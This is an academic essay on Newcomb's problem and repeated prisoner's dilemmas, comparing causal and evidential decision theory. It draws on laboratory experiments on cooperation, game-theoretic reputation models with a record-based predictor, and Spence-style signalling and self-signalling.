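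An evidential reasoner may have a further reason to cooperate. If she is sure that her partner will adopt whichever of the two rules she adopts, she compares M in every round with K in every round and chooses grim trigger at any discount factor, even zero. A causal reasoner may be just as sure that they will choose alike, but he holds $x$ fixed when he compares the rules because his choice doesn't affect his partner's. The theories can therefore disagree even in a repeated dilemma when a player doubts that the partner will reciprocate or that another round will follow.

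### From the repeated dilemma to Newcomb's problem

Schmidt-Petri uses results about repeated dilemmas to answer Newcomb's problem. His argument has three steps:

1. Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating.
2. Players should defect in a single dilemma, but cooperation is the best outcome when the dilemma repeats indefinitely.
3. An agent should therefore take both boxes in a single Newcomb problem and one box in an indefinitely repeated one.

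If Nozick's story is ambiguous between the two versions, as Schmidt-Petri holds, each side of the dispute is right about one of them.

The advice about repeated dilemmas needs qualifying even before we apply it to Newcomb's problem. Mutual cooperation gives the players the largest joint payoff, but an individual player has a reason to cooperate only if the partner is likely enough to respond in kind. With Lewis's sums of a thousand and a million, the required probability is tiny, so the qualification makes little difference in practice. It would matter much more if the two sums were closer in value.

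In *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different difficulty about what the numbers in the payoff table mean. He points out that if they measure everything the players care about, defection is right in every round because it dominates. Repetition makes a difference only when the numbers are something like money, which the players want to accumulate. In his example, a player meets a tit-for-tat partner a hundred times. In each round, both get $10 if they cooperate and $5 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and a lone cooperator nothing. The player makes $1,005 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, but only $510 by always defecting.

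If the player cares about total earnings, Schwarz would say that the early rounds are not true dilemmas. Defection may no longer dominate once the table includes the value of future rounds, as it did with $W_1$ and $W_2$. This leaves the case for cooperating intact, but it shows that repetition does not refute the dominance argument.

#### Are the two problems the same?

Schmidt-Petri follows Lewis in treating the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem as identical, a view other philosophers have questioned. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reviews and rejects objections by Sobel, who doubts that the identity holds in general, and by José Luis Bermúdez, who claimed in 2013 that the two problems require the players to have incompatible beliefs. Newcomb's problem is puzzling because the agent is confident that the prediction will match the choice. If a prisoner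 is equally confident that the other prisoner will choose as she does, she no longer takes seriously the outcomes in which their choices differ, and so she seems to face a simple choice between a million and a thousand.

This objection is not strong, because Newcomb's problem does not require near-certainty. Lewis showed that CDT and EDT already conflict when the agent's confidence in a match is just above one half. A prisoner who is 60% confident has to take all four outcomes seriously, and CDT and EDT still recommend opposite choices. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

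Bermúdez also argued that a prisoner makes a strategic choice, whose outcome depends on another person who is working out what to do in the same way, while Newcomb's agent makes a parametric choice, treating the rest of the world as fixed. Badici replies that Newcomb's problem has enough game-theoretic elements for two instances of it, side by side, to form a strategic game. That seems enough for Lewis, whose argument concerns a single choice and requires only the right payoffs and the right connection between the two acts. It is not enough for Schmidt-Petri, because cooperation in a repeated dilemma depends on how a partner responds to earlier moves, and nothing in Lewis's argument guarantees that a predictor will respond at all.

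#### Predictors without payoffs

Nozick's story gives the predictor no payoffs, so they have to be added to turn it into a dilemma. Sobel describes what they must be like. In the versions he counts as dilemmas, the agent takes both boxes and the predictor forecasts this, although both would prefer that the agent take one box and the predictor forecast that. A predictor who only wants to be right doesn't fit this description, because it is equally satisfied with either outcome. It also has no temptation to defect, since it gains nothing by leaving the box empty for an agent who will take only that box.

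Such a predictor has no motive to punish anyone, but its accurate forecasts can have the same effect as punishment. Suppose it expects one-boxing from an agent who has never taken both boxes, and permanent two-boxing from an agent who has. An agent who knows this faces the same payoffs as with a grim-trigger partner, so it one-boxes if $\delta$ is at least 0.001, and the forecast is right. If the agent ever takes both boxes, it expects every later opaque box to be empty and has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind. It keeps taking both, and the forecast is right again.

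The predictor could be equally accurate if it expected two-boxing in every round, whatever the record. One-boxing would then never lead it to fill a box in a later round, so a causal reasoner would take both boxes each time, just as the predictor expected. Repeated play with a predictor therefore has multiple equilibria, as the repeated dilemma does, even though the predictor has no stake in the money.

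One-boxing may also be attractive because people treat the predictor as a partner. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, suggests that one-boxers reason cooperatively rather than evidentially. Two prisoners can together bring about the outcome in which both decline the thousand, although neither can do so alone, and this collective causal power makes cooperation attractive. People naturally assume they share a similar power with Newcomb's predictor, but Hurley thinks this assumption is unwarranted. Her proposal would also explain why almost nobody wants to follow evidential reasoning in Nozick's story about the scholar's son, who cannot cooperate with a gene.

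In a repeated problem, an agent can have some causal influence on later predictions, but only if the predictor learns from its choices. A causal reasoner may therefore have reason to follow Schmidt-Petri's advice and one-box when the predictor uses the agent's past choices, but not when it reads the agent's DNA. Neither recommendation depends on whether Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

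#### The supposed ambiguity

Schmidt-Petri also argues that an accurate prediction is unsurprising and does not require a supernatural predictor. His reason is that the dilemma is symmetrical, so two players who both maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly. But this reasoning gives the same forecast for every rational agent, while the people who face the boxes make different choices, and Nozick's predictor is supposed to be right about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Among Gardner's readers who chose one box or both, a predictor that forecast two-boxing for everyone would have been correct for about 29% of them, and one that forecast one-boxing for about 71%.

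Explaining the dispute by the story's ambiguity has a similar weakness. If the two sides disagreed only because they imagined different numbers of rounds, they should agree once told that the agent plays only once. Some readers might change their minds, but defenders of EDT recommend taking one box in a single play too, because their calculation doesn't include later rounds.

### Experiments on indefinitely repeated dilemmas

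Laboratory experiments can test whether people cooperate more when they have a causal incentive to do so. Experimenters usually create a game with no known end by determining at random, after each round, whether play continues. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used this method with 266 undergraduates at New York University. The students played anonymously through computers and got a new, randomly chosen partner after each repeated game. Each played between 23 and 77 such games, which gave them time to learn.

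The probability of another round was either one half or three quarters. Mutual defection paid each player 25 points, a lone defector got 50, and a lone cooperator got 12. Mutual cooperation paid each player 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session. For each combination, the table gives the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation. It also gives how confident a player must be that their partner plays grim trigger, rather than always defects, for cooperating to be worthwhile. The last two columns show how often students cooperated in the first round.

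| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Lowest chance that sustains cooperation | Confidence needed | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | Never enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
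| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, the chance of another round made little consistent difference to cooperation. Across all games, a higher chance increased cooperation at every payoff for mutual cooperation, and more than tripled it when that payoff was worth 40 points. In the one treatment where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the earliest games to 5.5% in games that began after more than 110 rounds of play. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, it rose only from 39% to 50% over the same period. That average combines a rise from 47% to 71% in treatments where cooperation was risk dominant with a fall from 31% to 22% in those where it was not.

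The confidence column accounts for much of this pattern. Except in the two treatments that required the most confidence, cooperation was more common when less confidence was required. Students apparently needed both a future in which cooperation could benefit them and enough confidence that a stranger would return it. With Lewis's sums and a continuation probability of three quarters, the required confidence would be about one in three thousand, far below that in any of the experiment's treatments.

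Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where an equilibrium could sustain cooperation, and 14% did where none could. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 53% and 17%. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-written, but the main results also hold in the data from other researchers.

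Subjects' inexperience explains why early experiments found that the continuation probability had only a small effect on cooperation. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had subjects play one repeated game for each condition against a programmed opponent. Cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the continuation probability rose from 0.105 to 0.895. From the pooled data, the survey estimates that the same change would raise cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. People seem to learn the value of future rounds by playing, even though most can estimate fairly well how long a game will last.

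A longer game might encourage cooperation even when players know when it will end. To control for this, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a fixed, known number of rounds. Subjects cooperated more when the end was random.

The most direct evidence about motives comes from an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. Players could submit one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more often in the choice for a round that was not the last, which suggests that they were trying to influence later rounds. Very few cooperated in a final round after learning that their partner was cooperating in it, so gratitude seems to explain little. But cooperation could not be an equilibrium in that game, so some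 subjects also cooperated more than the theory predicts.

These findings show that people respond to causal incentives, but not that they follow CDT. A player who already knows that her partner is cooperating has no evidential reason to cooperate in a last round, so EDT, like CDT, recommends defection there. The collapse of cooperation in the least favourable treatment is also inconclusive. If players there choose between grim trigger and permanent defection, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if she is more than 73% confident that her partner will choose the same rule as she does. Students who kept meeting defectors had little reason to be so confident.

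Subjects follow rules that make cooperation worthwhile. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports strategies, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together account for most of the strategies. Subjects' expectations of a new partner also depend on their previous partners. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating is about 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though the next partner is probably a different person.

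## Reputation and what an opponent learns about one's type

When two players meet repeatedly, each one's past play is good evidence of what it will do next. A player who follows grim trigger uses this evidence only to decide whether to punish. An opponent can also use a player's past play to infer the player's type, and then choose the best response to that type.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, separate two senses of "reputation". People often say that a player in a repeated dilemma has a reputation for cooperating, which a single defection would destroy. In their view, this use of the word describes an equilibrium such as grim trigger without adding anything to the analysis. If everyone already knows the players' payoffs and options, the game that remains after a thousand cooperative rounds is the same as the game at the start, so players have no theoretical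 reason to expect more cooperation than before.

An opponent can learn from a player's record only if the opponent is unsure about something the record is evidence for or against. In the second sense of "reputation", the opponent is unsure about the player's type, a fixed feature such as its preferences or its rule of play. The player's reputation is then the probability others assign to the player having a given type.

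### Updating after one choice

Suppose a record-based predictor thinks that an agent may be one of two types. A commitment type takes one box in every round, whatever the payoffs. An ordinary type wants money and takes one box or both depending on which pays more over time. Let $\mu$ be the predictor's probability that the agent is the commitment type, and $x$ the probability that an ordinary agent would one-box in this round. The predictor then expects one-boxing with probability

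$$p = \mu + (1-\mu)x.$$

If the agent does take one box, Bayes' rule gives the new reputation:

$$\mu' = \frac{\mu}{p}.$$

The numerator is $\mu$ because the commitment type was certain to one-box. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $x = 0.2$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability 0.208, and seeing it raises the reputation to about 0.048. If the agent takes both boxes, its reputation falls to zero permanently, because a commitment type would never have done so.

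The less the predictor expected a choice, the more it learns from it. If it was sure that ordinary agents take both boxes, seeing the agent one-box once proves that the agent is the commitment type, but if it was sure that ordinary agents one-box too, it learns nothing about the agent's type.

This predictor leaves the box empty after seeing the agent take both because it expects the agent to take both again, not to punish the agent as a grim-trigger partner would. It would fill the box as soon as it had reason to expect otherwise.

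### At most six empty boxes

Suppose the predictor wants only to be right, so it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least as likely as not to one-box. If it were certain that the agent was not the commitment type, it could expect two-boxing in every round and always be right. A one percent chance that the agent is the commitment type is enough to change this.

Let the agent take one box in every round. Whenever it finds the box empty, $p$ was below one half, so dividing by $p$ more than doubles its reputation. When the box is full, its reputation stays the same or rises, because $p$ is at most 1. After $T$ rounds,

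$$\mu_T = \frac{0.01}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T} \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T \ge 0.01.$$

At most six of these factors can be below one half, because $(1/2)^6$ is about 0.016 and $(1/2)^7$ is about 0.008. The agent therefore finds at most six empty boxes, however long the game lasts.

The table follows a predictor that is about as stubborn as possible. In each of the first six rounds, it adjusts its opinion of ordinary agents so that the overall probability it assigns to one-boxing stays at 0.49.

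| Round | Reputation before the choice | Probability of one-boxing | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 6 | 0.354 | 0.49 | Empty |
| 7 | 0.722 | At least 0.722 | Full |

By the seventh round, the predictor would have to expect one-boxing even if it were certain that an ordinary agent would take both boxes.

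In general, the number of empty boxes is less than $\log_2(1/\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is the agent's initial reputation. A prior of one in a million allows at most nineteen, and the agent may find none. If the predictor expects ordinary agents to one-box too, it fills the box from the first round and the agent's reputation stays at 0.01 throughout. The predictor can fill the box while nearly sure that the agent is an imitator, because its forecast depends only on what it expects the agent to do.

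### What a patient player can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and can see everything that happened before. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to publicly. If the opponents give some positive probability to a type that always plays this action, the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound. This bound approaches the payoff from public commitment as the long-lived player's discount factor approaches one.

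Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the theorem with a firm that chooses how much effort to put in while its customers choose between a customised and a standard product. The firm's payoffs are as follows.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

This is Newcomb's table with M = 2 and K = 1. High effort corresponds to one-boxing, and customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is more likely than not, just as the predictor fills the box only if it expects one-boxing. If the customers know that the firm is ordinary and the firm is patient enough, any average payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in equilibrium. If there is even a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, a sufficiently patient firm has no equilibrium payoff near 1. For the firm to earn so little, its customers would have to expect low effort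 in most rounds. If the firm then exerted high effort every time, they would keep being surprised, and Bayes' rule limits how often that can happen.

With the original sums, the public commitment is worth M in every round. In the worst case, the six empty boxes all come first, and always one-boxing is then worth

$$\frac{\delta^6 M}{1-\delta}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$ the guarantee is about 5.3 million dollars, compared with 10,000 for always taking both boxes when the opaque box is always empty. The guaranteed average per round is about 531,000 dollars at $\delta = 0.9$, 941,000 at 0.99 and 994,000 at 0.999. It rises because the number of rounds with an empty box stays the same, while a more patient agent gives more weight to the rounds that follow.

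An agent would do slightly better to be known for randomising than for always one-boxing. The predictor would also fill the box for an agent it knew tossed a fair coin each time, and that agent would average M + K/2. Mailath and Samuelson find the same for their firm, which would get 2⅓ per round from a public commitment to high effort two-thirds of the time. But a reputation for mixing takes longer to establish, because the predictor has to distinguish the mixture from behaviour that would make it leave the box empty.

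### Why a causal reasoner invests

If the opaque box is empty in the first few rounds, a causal reasoner loses a thousand dollars each time it takes only that box. It accepts the loss because the predictor's later expectations depend on its recorded choices. Always one-boxing is worth more than always taking both from an empty box when $\delta^6 M > K$, which holds for any discount factor above about 0.32. With a prior of one in a million, the exponent is 19 and the threshold rises to about 0.70.

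The agent could also build a reputation for taking only the opaque box, then exploit it by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. If this convinces the predictor that the agent will always take both from then on, the agent is in the same position as with a grim-trigger partner, and exploiting the reputation is worthwhile only if $\delta$ is below 0.001.

The predictor infers the agent's type from its choice, but the agent makes no such inference. It knows that it is an ordinary agent and does not take its own one-boxing as a sign that it is anything else. Its reasoning is causal, though it may look evidential, because it one-boxes today in the expectation that this will lead the predictor to fill the box next week. It may even be counting on the predictor to reach a false conclusion about its type.

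EDT recommends the same policy as CDT if the agent remembers the past rounds and knows how the predictor makes its forecasts, because today's choice then gives the agent no further evidence about what is in today's box.

### What the guarantee depends on

The predictor must start with some doubt, because if $\mu_0$ is zero, dividing it by $p$ leaves it at zero, and the predictor can keep expecting two-boxing forever. The prior can be very small, though. Mailath and Samuelson stress that the bound depends on no other feature of the predictor's beliefs, so the predictor may also give substantial probability to many eccentric types. It would be odd for a predictor in Newcomb's problem to have no doubt, since many of the people who faced the boxes before presumably took one on principle.

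The predictor must also see the choices. Fudenberg and Levine note that their result needs modifying when the stage game is not simultaneous, because opponents may then be unable to tell strategies apart. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, customers first decide whether to buy, and they learn about a firm's effort only if they buy. A firm that customers distrust sells nothing, so it cannot show them they are wrong. The same would happen to an agent whose predictor sent away anyone it expected to take both boxes. If the agent had a reputation of 0.01 and the predictor thought ordinary agents were greedy, the agent would never get to choose.

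The reputation must also be one that opponents reward. This requirement separates Newcomb's problem from the prisoner's dilemma more sharply than the objections to Lewis did. A predictor that expects one-boxing fills the box because that makes its forecast correct. A prisoner who plays only once takes his thousand even if he expects the other prisoner to decline his. A reputation for always declining is therefore worth nothing against a series of one-time partners. To benefit from reputation, a prisoner would need to be known for returning cooperation and to face partners who have future rounds of their own.

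Unlike a predictor that tries only to get each forecast right, an opponent who cares about future payoffs may be sure what the player will do and still not give her best reply in the current round. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, adapted from Schmidt (1993), the opponent expects the player's Stackelberg action in every round. She gives her best reply only every other round, because there is a one in ten chance that she faces a type that would punish her for leaving this routine. Her payoff from the routine is almost 9.5 per round, while her payoff from testing the player would be at most 9.1. The player's own payoff can be close to the lowest that it could guarantee itself without any reputation.

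### Reputations that fade

A reputation takes longer to build if the predictor learns about past choices from reports that are sometimes wrong. Mailath and Samuelson measure how much an observer learns on average from each report by its relative entropy, which measures how badly the observer's forecast fits the true probabilities. If reports are right two times in three, the relative entropy is at least 0.057 for each empty box, compared with 0.69 when the predictor sees the choice itself. With a prior of 0.01, the upper bound on the expected number of empty boxes rises from six to 81. A sufficiently patient agent can still secure nearly M per round because it can wait that long.

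Keeping the reputation is harder. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove that a player cannot permanently sustain a reputation for behaviour that is not an equilibrium of the stage game. Opponents almost surely learn that an ordinary player is ordinary if any choice can produce any report and the reports are accurate enough on average to distinguish the choices in the long run. Taking one box from a predictor that will fill it is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because the agent would rather take both.

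The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor stayed unsure about the agent's type forever. The reports would then have to look the same for both types, so the predictor would believe that an ordinary agent one-boxes about as reliably as a committed one. It would fill the box, and one more report would hardly change its belief about the agent's type. An ordinary agent who realised this could take both boxes with almost no damage to its reputation. But then the two types would behave differently, and the predictor would eventually learn the agent's type from the reports.

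A lapse can do little damage to an agent's reputation when the predictor sees only noisy reports of its choices. Suppose reports are right 90% of the time, the agent's reputation is 0.8, and the predictor thinks an ordinary agent would one-box with probability 0.95. A report of two-boxing then has probability 0.10 if the agent is the commitment type and 0.14 if it is ordinary. After such a report, the reputation falls only to about 0.74, and the next box is still full. If the predictor had seen the choice itself, the reputation would have fallen to zero. Perfect observation therefore allows permanent reputations, because an agent whose first lapse will expose it has a reason never to lapse.

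This theorem seems to conflict with the payoff guarantee, which Fudenberg and Levine extended to noisy observation in 1992. Cripps and colleagues trace the apparent conflict to the order in which the two results fix their quantities. The guarantee fixes the prior first, then considers the value of the game to a sufficiently patient player at the start. The fading result fixes the player's patience first, then considers the distant future, when the reputation has become too small for that player to profit from it. In the firm's game with reports that are right two times in three, a patient firm can expect at least 1.75 per round at the outset, but in some equilibria play almost certainly ends in low effort and standard products forever.

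An agent that loses its reputation may still get the money. Once the predictor knows that the agent is ordinary, they are back in the kind of game that can have several equilibria. Cripps and colleagues analyse a game with the same payoffs as the firm's. By their formula, if reports are right 90% of the time, a patient player known to be ordinary can still average up to 1.875 out of a possible 2, because opponents can respond to bad reports by withholding trust for a while. If reports are right only two times in three, the player can average at most 1.

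A reputation can last if opponents remain uncertain about a player's type. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists several mechanisms from earlier work that can sustain this uncertainty, including competition between long-lived players, types that change over time and opponents with short memories. When types can change, for example, customers who fear that a good firm may have been replaced by a bad one never become certain about it, so each new report still matters and the firm keeps making an effort.

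### When concern for reputation does harm

So far, the wish to look good has led agents to do what their opponents want. In the model of *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), that wish destroys all the value of the relationship. Mailath and Samuelson present a version about a doctor. Half of his patients need a transplant and half need aspirin, and only he can tell which. An ordinary doctor wants to give the right treatment, because he and the patient each gain $u$ from it and each lose $w$ from the wrong one, where $w > u$. There is a small chance that he is a bad type who gives everyone a transplant. Later patients can see which treatments he gave but not which ones earlier patients needed.

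Suppose clients will consult him until their suspicion passes some limit. When it is just below the limit, one more transplant will end his career, even if the person needs it. Giving aspirin instead is bad medicine, but it proves that he is not the bad type. If clients always return to a doctor they know to be ordinary, he does better by giving aspirin when

$$\delta u - (1-\delta)w > (1-\delta)u.$$

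With $u = 1$ and $w = 2$, this holds for any discount factor above three quarters. But clients can work out that he will give aspirin to everyone when suspicion is near the limit, so they stop consulting him earlier. That lowers the limit, and the same reasoning rules out the new limit and every lower one. A sufficiently far-sighted doctor therefore gets no clients at all, even though he and they want exactly the same thing.

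*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine 2004) identifies a wider class of games with this problem. One key feature of these games is that the short-lived players can choose not to take part. Newcomb's predictor makes a forecast in every round and always sees the choice, so the agent doesn't face this problem. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. The example still matters here because repetition leads CDT and EDT to agree on an act that leaves everyone worse off. Both recommend that a doctor close to the limit prescribe aspirin, since the benefit to his reputation is an effect of what he prescribes and therefore counts under CDT as well as EDT.

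### Short and edited records

The copying predictor remembered only the previous choice, and a patient agent one-boxed against it in every round but the final one. A predictor that reasons about types can have an equally short memory with different results. Mailath and Samuelson describe a simple case of a 2011 model by Liu, which also applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor sees only the previous choice and thinks the commitment type is at least as likely as not. In one equilibrium, an ordinary agent takes both boxes whenever it one-boxed in the previous round. Taking both boxes reveals its type, so it then one-boxes half the time until it has restored its record, and takes both boxes again in the next round.

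The predictor can't be sure what an exposed agent will do, so it fills the box with a probability that leaves the agent indifferent between its options. With Newcomb's payoffs this probability is

$$1 - \frac{K}{\delta M},$$

or about 0.9989 at $\delta = 0.9$. The agent's cycle of building and exploiting is worth exactly M per round from the moment it has a clean record, so it earns no more than by one-boxing every time. CDT allows either course. Someone who watched such an agent take both boxes could not conclude that it was impatient or had miscalculated.

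Longer memories can produce similar cycles. In a related model by Liu and Skrzypacz, opponents see a fixed number of recent rounds, and the player exploits its reputation as soon as the visible record is clean. If the record is long enough, a very patient player still gets close to the commitment payoff after every history. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds a class of games in which a patient player can secure the commitment payoff no matter how short the memory is. In those games, it is never optimal to exploit a positive reputation and restore it later, so the cycles do not arise.

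A one-bit record can be enough to influence behaviour. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), people meet one partner when young and another when old, and the only record carried from the first meeting to the second is whether a person has a stigma. A young opportunist must weigh the gain from exploiting his partner now against the value of a clear record later. The paper adds that others must consider who tends to reach old age with a clear record, and that clearing records to appear forgiving may remove the incentive not to exploit a partner.

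Outcomes are much worse when the agent controls the record. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a firm that can pay a small amount to delete evidence of what it did in a round, as when a seller bribes a buyer to remove a bad review. Customers see the remaining record but not how much is missing. The firm's payoffs are again those of Newcomb's problem in different units, so his result applies to an agent that can, for a small payment, delete the record of rounds in which it took both boxes.

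Pei proves that if an opportunistic firm can delete its lapses and its expected lifespan is long enough, its average payoff in every equilibrium is close to what it would get with no trust at all. In the boxes, that payoff is K per round. Any firm can have a clean record, so customers can learn only from the record's length. An honest firm with a long life would usually have a very long record, so a newcomer with a short one looks suspicious and needs many rounds to gain trust. But an opportunist can easily keep its current standing by deleting its lapses, so it will make the effort to be honest only if each additional good round improves its prospects quickly. Trust cannot grow both slowly enough to fit the customers' inferences and quickly enough to motivate the firm.

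A small chance of opportunism is enough to cause this failure, so the positive prior that guaranteed nearly M when the record could not be edited guarantees almost nothing here. *Dynamic Persuasion (2026)* examines whether censoring encourages sellers to build trust and then exploit it, in a related case where buyers of refurbished phones rely on a censored score.

### Telling a committed agent from an imitator

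An ordinary agent gains from its reputation because its record looks the same as a committed agent's. Suppose that after each round the predictor also gets a hint about the agent's type, perhaps from a crude brain scan, and the agent's choices do not affect these hints. Over many rounds, the predictor will learn the type from the hints alone.

Mailath and Samuelson, drawing on work by Wiseman and Hu, show that a patient agent can still gain something by imitation if the hints are unreliable, even though most of the rounds it cares about come after the predictor is almost sure that it is ordinary. Whenever the predictor expects two-boxing and sees the agent take one box, it sharply raises its probability that the agent is the commitment type. The hints then gradually lower that probability again. The table applies Mailath and Samuelson's bound to the boxes and gives the average payoff per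 round that a very patient agent can secure by always one-boxing.

| Accuracy of each hint | Guaranteed average per round |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | $1,000,000 |
| 60% | $883,000 |
| 70% | $511,000 |
| 75% | $208,000 |
| 78% or more | Nothing |

An agent can always get at least a thousand dollars by taking both boxes, so the guarantee is useless once hints are about 78% accurate. The agent may still do better than the guarantee if the predictor expects one-boxing from ordinary agents. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) examines the same conflict between actions that build a reputation and news that erodes it. In its model, a chain store plays a fixed number of rounds and wants potential competitors to think it will fight them. The paper shows when the news prevents the store from deterring nearly all of them.

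In the extreme case, the predictor inspects the agent before the first round and identifies its type with certainty. Suppose it then fills the box in every round for commitment types and leaves it empty for ordinary agents, whom it expects to take both boxes. An ordinary agent can one-box for a hundred rounds without changing any forecast. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes every time, as it does whenever a predictor inspects the agent and the agent cannot influence what it finds.

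EDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent knows what the inspection found. Suppose it does not know, and that, as in the first update, it assigns probability 0.01 to being the commitment type and 0.2 to an ordinary agent one-boxing. Under CDT, the chance of a full box is 0.01 whatever the agent does, so in the first round one-boxing is worth 10,000 dollars and taking both is worth 11,000. Under EDT, one-boxing raises the chance that the agent is the commitment type to 0.048, by the same formula the predictor used when it relied on the record. One-boxing is then worth about 48,000 dollars, while taking both is worth 1,000, since no commitment type would do it.

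An agent might object that it can't be the commitment type, because a commitment type would not deliberate about the payoffs. If that is right, the agent can infer from its own deliberation that the opaque box is empty, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. If some committed one-boxers also deliberate but are certain to one-box, the agent learns much less from its own deliberation, and the two theories still disagree in every round.

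## Signalling to others and to oneself

An agent that is unsure of its own type can learn about that type from its choice, just as a predictor can. Whether this gives the agent a reason to choose one way depends on what the inference leads to.

Suppose a man turns down a drink at an office party. His manager notices, concludes that he is reliable and recommends him for promotion. The next morning the man remembers refusing, feels more confident in his self-control and decides not to drink for a month. Suppose also that a gene inclines people to drink heavily and separately raises their risk of a stroke. His refusal is then some evidence that he doesn't carry the gene.

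CDT counts the promotion and the month without drinking in favour of refusing, because refusing helps to cause both. It treats them alike, even though refusing leads to the promotion by changing what the manager believes and to the month without drinking by changing what the man himself believes. But refusing can't change whether he has the gene, so only EDT counts the lower risk of a stroke, and it does so only if refusing gives him new evidence about the gene.

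A single act can be evidence in all these ways at once, so it is hard to tell from people's behaviour which theory they follow, especially when they are trying to convince themselves.

### Why a signal must cost some people more

Economists call an observable act a signal if observers infer the actor's type from it. Michael Spence published the standard model in 1973, with education as his example. In a version with simpler figures, half of all workers are worth $100,000 to an employer and half are worth $50,000. Workers know which they are but employers don't, so employers pay each applicant what they expect him to be worth. Studying adds nothing to a worker's value, but each year of study costs an able worker $10,000 in money and effort, and a less able worker $20,000.

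Suppose employers pay $100,000 to anyone who has studied for four years and $50,000 to everyone else. An able worker who studies is left with $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 he would get without studying. A less able worker would be left with $20,000, so he doesn't study. Employers therefore judge both correctly, and nobody has a reason to change. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and so reveal their types. Any requirement between two and a half and five years would also separate them.

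In a pooling equilibrium, every type does the same thing, so the act doesn't reveal anyone's type. If employers think that workers who have studied are no better than average, nobody studies and everyone earns $75,000. Both types are better off than in the separating equilibrium, where able workers study only because employers would otherwise mistake them for less able ones.

Education separates more able workers from less able ones only because studying costs the less able more. If a year of study cost everyone $10,000, less able workers would study for four years too, since that would leave them with $60,000 instead of $50,000. Employers would discover that graduates were only average and stop paying them $100,000.

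The worker's reason to study is causal. He already knows how able he is, so he learns nothing about himself from his degree, and it pays only because of what employers infer from it. Studying is also the right choice for him under EDT. But a student who didn't know her own ability might take her willingness to study as evidence that it was high. If she cared about being able for its own sake, that would give her a further reason to study under EDT.

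### What one-boxing reveals

One-boxing costs every agent a thousand dollars. If all types also gain equally from a good record, either all of them have a reason to one-box or none does, so the choice reveals little about an agent's type. Agents may differ in patience, but against the copying predictor any agent with a discount factor above 0.001 has enough reason to one-box, so an observer who sees an agent do so can rule out only extreme impatience.

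Suppose the observer wants to identify agents who one-box on principle, and that keeping to the principle is worth $50,000 to them. At a discount factor of 0.9, a full box in the next round is worth $900,000 today, so both principled agents and agents who care only about money will leave $1,000 in the transparent box. To tell them apart, the observer would have to put between $900,000 and $950,000 in that box for one round. Agents who care only about money would then take both boxes, while principled agents would still take one.

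The agent can get the million without such a test, though, since the predictor, unlike an employer, doesn't need to know its type.

### Self-signalling

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec applied the idea of signalling to a single person in a series of papers that began in 1997. In their model, an act has outcome utility, which comes from its ordinary consequences, and diagnostic utility, which comes from what the act indicates about the person. If $x$ is the act and $\theta$ the person's type, the total can be written as

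$$u(x,\theta) + \sum_{\theta'} P(\theta' \mid x)\, v(\theta').$$

Here $v(\theta')$ is the value to the person of being type $\theta'$, and $P(\theta' \mid x)$ is the probability of being that type given the act. EDT uses the same kind of conditional probability. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe the model as a signalling game between two parts of the self that exist at the same time, such as ego and superego. One part acts on tastes that the other can only infer from the act.

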